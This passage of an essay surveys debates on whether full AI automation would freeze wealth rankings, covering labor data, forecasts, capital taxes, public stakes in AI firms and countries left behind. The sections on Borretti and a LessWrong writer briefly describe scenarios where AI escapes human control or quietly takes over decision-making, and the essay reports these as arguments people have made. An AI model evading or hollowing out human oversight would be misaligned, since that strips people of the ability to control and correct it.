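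Buyers might also keep paying for human services, as Imas has suggested. Trammell and Patel reply that full automation can leave some of these jobs in place, as long as machine-made alternatives are good enough that people don't shift their spending heavily toward the human version as machine-made things get cheap. Whether people would shift their spending depends on their tastes, so better engineering won't settle the question. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a joint interview with Trammell and Imas, the "relational sector" is the first candidate for what will stay scarce. If people spend most of their growing incomes there, human work could keep a large share of income.

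Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, thinks new firms and competition matter more than they do in the model. New firms take business from old ones, and Trammell and Patel agree that this has limited family dynasties, because founders and early employees own part of each new fortune. Like Laine, they expect this limit to end once AI systems do the work of founders. Competition between firms could still make goods cheaper for everyone.

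### The evidence up to late 2026

The clearest sign of trouble so far is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

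Employers mostly did this by hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra layoffs or lower base pay. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the difference. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. A stronger reason for caution is a Danish study, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI.

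Findings from Canada and France are also mixed. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, population change and trade tensions. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people were having more trouble getting highly exposed jobs, which fits the American pattern. Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France drew on a 2026 survey of some 7,000 firms, in which two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used generative AI. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

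The labor share has moved slightly in the direction the model predicts. Karger and colleagues put it at 55.48 percent of American output in 2025. Trammell and Patel note that the capital share of the nonfarm business sector has recently reached as much as 44 percent, while the capital share of the whole economy is lower and has changed less. They attribute some earlier swings to consumers shifting their spending between industries, which could also be happening now.

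Payroll records can show whether employers are replacing particular workers, and if capital's share of income kept rising as machines multiplied, that would suggest that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor had passed 1. But all these figures come from an economy that still needs people for most of its work. They can't show what wages would be once it no longer did, or whether the owners of capital would then save, spend or give away their money.

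There are only forecasts for that. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, a team that includes Trammell and the economist Kevin Bryan, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Respondents gave their overall expectations, then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, which is less than full automation. The economists gave this case a 14 percent chance.

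Their median forecast for 2050, if it happened, was a labor share of 45 percent, with the richest tenth of households owning 80 percent of wealth, up from 71 percent in 2023. They also expected median household income to grow from about $81,000 to $100,000 after inflation. As in the worked example, the labor share shrinks while living standards rise. AI specialists forecast a lower labor share, 40 percent, but still expected median income to rise.

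The economists disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Many of those who expected modest effects cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. All three spread while labor was still the bottleneck, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if AI removed that bottleneck.

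## Replies to the advice to get rich first

If nearly all income came from capital, buying some beforehand would seem sensible. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who wants a noticeable share of future wealth to start accumulating early, invest in private AI companies and take unusually large risks. Most people who try this will go bust, but they have no other hope of catching up with today's rich. Those who succeed should save almost everything and make it hard for their heirs to spend it. This advice is only for people who care about their rank in wealth rather than how much they will be able to buy. It also assumes that governments will not intervene to change the ranking.

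### Undoing the ranks by policy

Trammell has since moved to Epoch AI, where he and a colleague, Anson Ho, wrote *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026). The paper compares the main ways a government could share the gains and ranks them by how much control over capital they give ordinary people. It sets aside how much tax a state could raise.

| Scheme | What people receive | Their control over the capital |
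|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on shares the state owns | The state they elect also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote and collect dividends directly |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines or buildings of their own | They can also shut these down or destroy them |

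Trammell and Ho admit that the kill switches sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous. They compare the switches to strikes. Workers can withhold their labor, but people who no longer work would need something else to shut off.

The ranking reflects a worry that a basic income lasts only as long as the state chooses to pay it. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, above all the elderly. But the elderly are an easy case, because they paid in while they worked and today's taxpayers expect the same support in old age. Robot owners would have no such reason to support people who had never worked.

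Every scheme except philanthropy needs money or shares that the owners may not want to give up. Trammell and Patel would tax capital itself at steep, progressive rates, because taxing only income or spending would let a few people keep the machines and the power that comes with owning them. They would also tax large inheritances and subsidize small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they had meant to live on, so Trammell and Patel think taxing inheritances would discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive.

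A tax on capital can drive it abroad even if no existing factory moves, because owners can build the next one somewhere else. Suppose an investor has $1 million of machines in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax. She leaves the old machines where they are and puts all her new investment in the other country. At a return of 5 percent, her first year's earnings add $100,000 there. It takes between eight and nine years (Trammell and Patel say around a decade) before the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one. At a return of 100 percent, it takes less than a year. This assumes that the old machines keep their value. If they are AI chips that lose 30 percent a year, half of her capital in the high-tax country disappears within two years.

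Full automation would also let owners move capital to more places. A factory now has to be near skilled workers, but an automated one could run in an almost empty country, at sea or in space. Governments can put pressure on tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its bank secrecy. That worked partly because havens have small economies, and a haven that attracted the world's robots might outgrow all the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel's remaining hope, which they call tenuous, is that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce. Land can't be moved, but its share of the world's income is too small for a land tax to hold down inequality.

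Public ownership avoids part of this problem. Trammell and Ho point out that a shareholder collects dividends wherever a company moves, so a state that already held shares in the leading AI companies would keep its income if they left. It would still earn nothing from new companies founded abroad unless it bought shares in them too.

Something like this entered American politics in 2026. On April 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), OpenAI released a policy paper proposing a public wealth fund. The fund would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory". By June, President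 Trump was planning to discuss public stakes with AI companies and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half of their shares, though Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). In one survey, 69 percent of Americans supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund, the same share Sanders wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

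At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's article, a 5 percent stake in OpenAI is worth about $125 per American and a 50 percent stake about $1,250, neither of which is enough to live on. If the company grew a hundredfold, the larger stake would be worth about $125,000 per person, but only if the public got the shares before the growth. Tech workers want their own shares now for the same reason.

Such a policy would hinder people trying to build a dynastic fortune more than people trying to build some savings, because a progressive tax falls mainly on the largest fortunes.

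### How much rank would matter

Scott Alexander doubts that most people need to worry about their rank. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, his January 2025 reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten, lists eight reasons why wealth might not freeze in place, or why it might not be so bad if it did. One, which he finds "pretty likely", is that voters will lose patience with immortal, unemployed plutocrats and tax them until fortunes even out. Others include AI killing everyone, tycoons dividing their fortunes among thousands of children, and people moving into virtual worlds where anyone can be the richest person around.

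In one of his examples, everyone receives a basic income of $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in a year, a figure he picked for illustration. Someone who lives on half the payment and invests the other $25,000 has $25 million a year later, while someone who started with $1 billion has $1 trillion. The billionaire has 40,000 times as much both before and after the growth. If prices don't rise to match, poverty ends, but the ranking by wealth stays as frozen as Laine feared.

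The example also creates inequality among ordinary people. A neighbor who spent the whole payment can start saving only when the next $50,000 arrives. If he does, and the same return continues for another year, he ends up with $25 million while the early saver has about $25 billion. Alexander suggests that the most striking inequality might therefore be between generations, with people alive today seeming like gods to those born centuries later. This version still has a cutoff, but everyone now alive who can save a little meets it.

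Alexander was more dismissive at the start of 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He sees only a "tiny shoreline" of futures, between extinction and abundance for everyone, in which oligarchs capture the wealth. Even in those futures, he expects charity to be enough. He reasons that because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. His main complaint is that the last years in which anyone can get rich would also be the last in which anyone can affect history, and he thinks a dull business-software startup would be a poor use of them. Laine had wanted readers to draw much the same lesson.

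Some readers disliked the moon example, and Alexander restated the argument more soberly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are today if society redistributed 1 percent of its wealth, because 1 percent of an economy a hundred times larger equals the whole economy today. After millionfold growth, 0.0001 percent would be enough. For comparison, he estimates that Americans now redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

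He concedes that people in the first industries AI disrupts may have a very bad time before the growth arrives, and recommends having savings for that period. But he doubts that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune brings much more than pride. He also doesn't think anyone has to join an AI lab, since the public can buy shares in Google, or in Amazon and Microsoft for an indirect stake in the other labs.

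The $2.5 million figure assumes that a small investor's shares grow as fast as the economy, which they might not if most of the growth goes to private companies. Trammell and Patel also mention that share prices could fall even while dividends rise. In 2025, Alexander himself had recommended index funds over AI stocks, because IBM didn't get rich from the computer revolution, nor Yahoo from the internet. He therefore accepts a mild version of the advice he mocks, which is to own some shares in a broad fund before the growth comes.

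Alexander has shown that the owners' gift to everyone else could be tiny, but commenters on Astral Codex Ten asked who could make them give it. One wrote that people without shares would depend "exclusively" on politics and law for their income. Workers today can refuse an offer that is too low, but people living on a basic income have nothing to withhold, so a government could halve the payments of anyone with the wrong opinions. Others asked what would happen if Amodei broke his pledge, or if someone else ended up with the galaxies. A more hopeful reader replied that 236 billionaires have promised to give away at least half their wealth and that one might be enough. Someone who had worked with rich donors for most of a career answered that they give sincerely to narrow causes, but always too little, or with too many conditions, to change most people's lives.

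Another argument is that rank would still matter however rich everyone became. In the epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the transition goes unusually well, wealth from before AGI turns into permanent ownership of galaxies. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 post on LessWrong, says that future would be something to be grateful for but objects to treating the inequality as acceptable. It argues that extra mansions soon stop improving anyone's life, but extra years of life might not. If a mind can keep running for as long as its energy lasts, the owner of 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as the owner of one. The post acknowledges that even the owner of one galaxy would live for an extremely long time.

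The post proposes two safeguards that don't require taking anything from the rich. The first is to give everyone a share of space that they can't sell. This is meant to avoid what happened after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary Russians sold their vouchers for state companies cheaply and a few people soon controlled the companies. The second is to leave distant regions unassigned until later generations can compete for them. A commenter objected that people could win those competitions by cloning themselves.

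### Whether wealth would protect its owners

Alexander's saver and the owner of 1,000 galaxies both need someone to enforce their claims. Fernando Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, argues that nobody would keep enforcing them, and that billionaires would end up like the workers they replaced.

In Borretti's account, AI and robots first replace the workers, which leaves society as a pyramid with machines at the bottom, the state at the top and a thin layer of shareholders in between. The machines can work without the shareholders and take orders directly from the state. Then a war threatens the state's survival, and the government wants to requisition factories. The owners sue, and the government arrests them and takes their shares. Doing this today would hurt the government later, because people work and invest less when they expect to lose the proceeds, but AI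 would keep working for the new board.

After that, the government's own leaders lose control. They need sleep, know less than their machines and decide more slowly, so a state at war gains an advantage each time it lets AI make another decision. Eventually the leaders only choose from options that AI has drawn up.

These steps make different assumptions about who controls the AI. Workers can lose their jobs while the owners remain in charge. The seizure requires AI to obey the state instead of the shareholders. The last step doesn't require AI to rebel, since it might still follow every order, but by then human control is a formality. Borretti also doubts that a superhuman mind would be content to serve people forever. His argument about the rich doesn't depend on that claim, which is about alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

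The seizure is the weakest step in Borretti's argument. He says the disagreement depends on how much political power the rich have, and he thinks they have little. But if wealthy people already fund the campaigns and choose the officials, they may have little reason to fear the state. He also relies on a war to trigger the seizure. In peacetime, a democracy might instead tax the owners, as Trammell and Patel recommend.

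A writer on LessWrong reaches a conclusion close to Borretti's by comparing AI to the soldiers on whom ancient Rome's senators depended. The senators' slave estates outcompeted free farmers, many of whom fell into debt and dependence, and later emperors bound tenants to the land by law. The senators had an underclass, but they needed soldiers from outside their own class to maintain the system, and by the eighth century they had ceased to be the ruling class in almost all of the former western empire.

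The same writer then divides the future by who controls AI. If it escapes human control, existing wealth is irrelevant. If it stays under control and one group of owners defeats the rest, that group has a reason to strip its rivals of their wealth. The Roman general Sulla did this to senators who had backed the other side, and killed those he caught. In this second case, being visibly rich would make a person a target even if AI never disobeyed its owners.

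The Roman timescale fits this argument poorly. The senators kept their position for centuries, and some of their families survived by joining the new order, whereas the writer expects the equivalent position under AI to last perhaps only years. Many people who fear falling into the underclass would accept what the senators had.

A defender of getting rich can reply that money helps in futures where property survives and does little harm in futures where it doesn't. I think this reply would be hard to refute for ordinary savings, and the LessWrong writer concedes that having money is mostly better than not having it.

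The case for getting rich first is weaker for someone who does so by speeding up AGI, since that person may make the worse futures more likely. *Contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* adds that people who expect wealth rankings to freeze will take reckless bets and resist any safety measure that might delay their payday.

### Lines between countries

Most of the people with something to fear live outside Silicon Valley. Over about the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import equipment and techniques and move underused workers into more productive jobs. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up growth to slow or end once capital can replace labor. Countries' relative incomes would then stay roughly proportional to their starting capital per person, so a country with a tenth of America's capital per person would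 continue to have about a tenth of America's income per person.

Oil has helped Gulf states attract data centers, but few countries could rely on natural resources in this way. These resources earn a small part of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the ones in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Trammell and Patel consider redistribution between countries even more utopian than a global tax on capital.

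Anton Leicht, writing in Asterisk, argues that the Americans who worry most about the underclass are among the best protected from it. Their government can tax AI companies, restrict automation or even seize the labs, which gives the companies a reason to support policies that reassure voters. AI profits also add to the American tax base. If the labor market changes rather than collapses, displaced Americans can look for work across one large economy with few internal barriers. Americans are safer only by comparison, though, because these protections depend on voters keeping their power after their work loses its value. By Leicht's count, 193 other countries have no leading AI developer to tax or regulate.

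Those countries may not even be able to buy the best AI. Leicht reports that when Anthropic announced a limited release of its Claude Mythos 5 model in April 2026, the initial list of users included no company or government outside the United States. The Trump administration's export controls later effectively cut off global access to another model, Claude Fable 5. Leicht thinks even a two-month delay could compound in fields such as cybersecurity and financial trading, where one side's AI competes directly with the other's.

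He calls the result a periphery rather than an underclass because these countries would keep getting richer, but much more slowly than the leaders. They resemble Alexander's moon owners, who are well off but permanently behind. However, falling behind would threaten more than a country's pride, because it would also leave the country militarily weak.

Leicht's advice is mainly for "middle powers", advanced economies without leading AI developers. He warns them against walling off their markets to protect homegrown AI, because their companies would fall behind without good tools. He suggests they offer sites and electricity for American data centers in exchange for guaranteed access. He also wants them to defend the parts of the supply chain that others can't do without, such as the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines or South Korea's memory chips. He admits that no such position lasts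 forever.

The advice to buy capital early may make more sense in these countries than in California. A teacher in Kenya can't vote to tax OpenAI, but she may be able to buy a fund that holds American shares, and her government could buy shares on behalf of all its citizens. But poor countries have little money to invest, and a foreign shareholder depends on the courts and lawmakers of a country where she can't vote.
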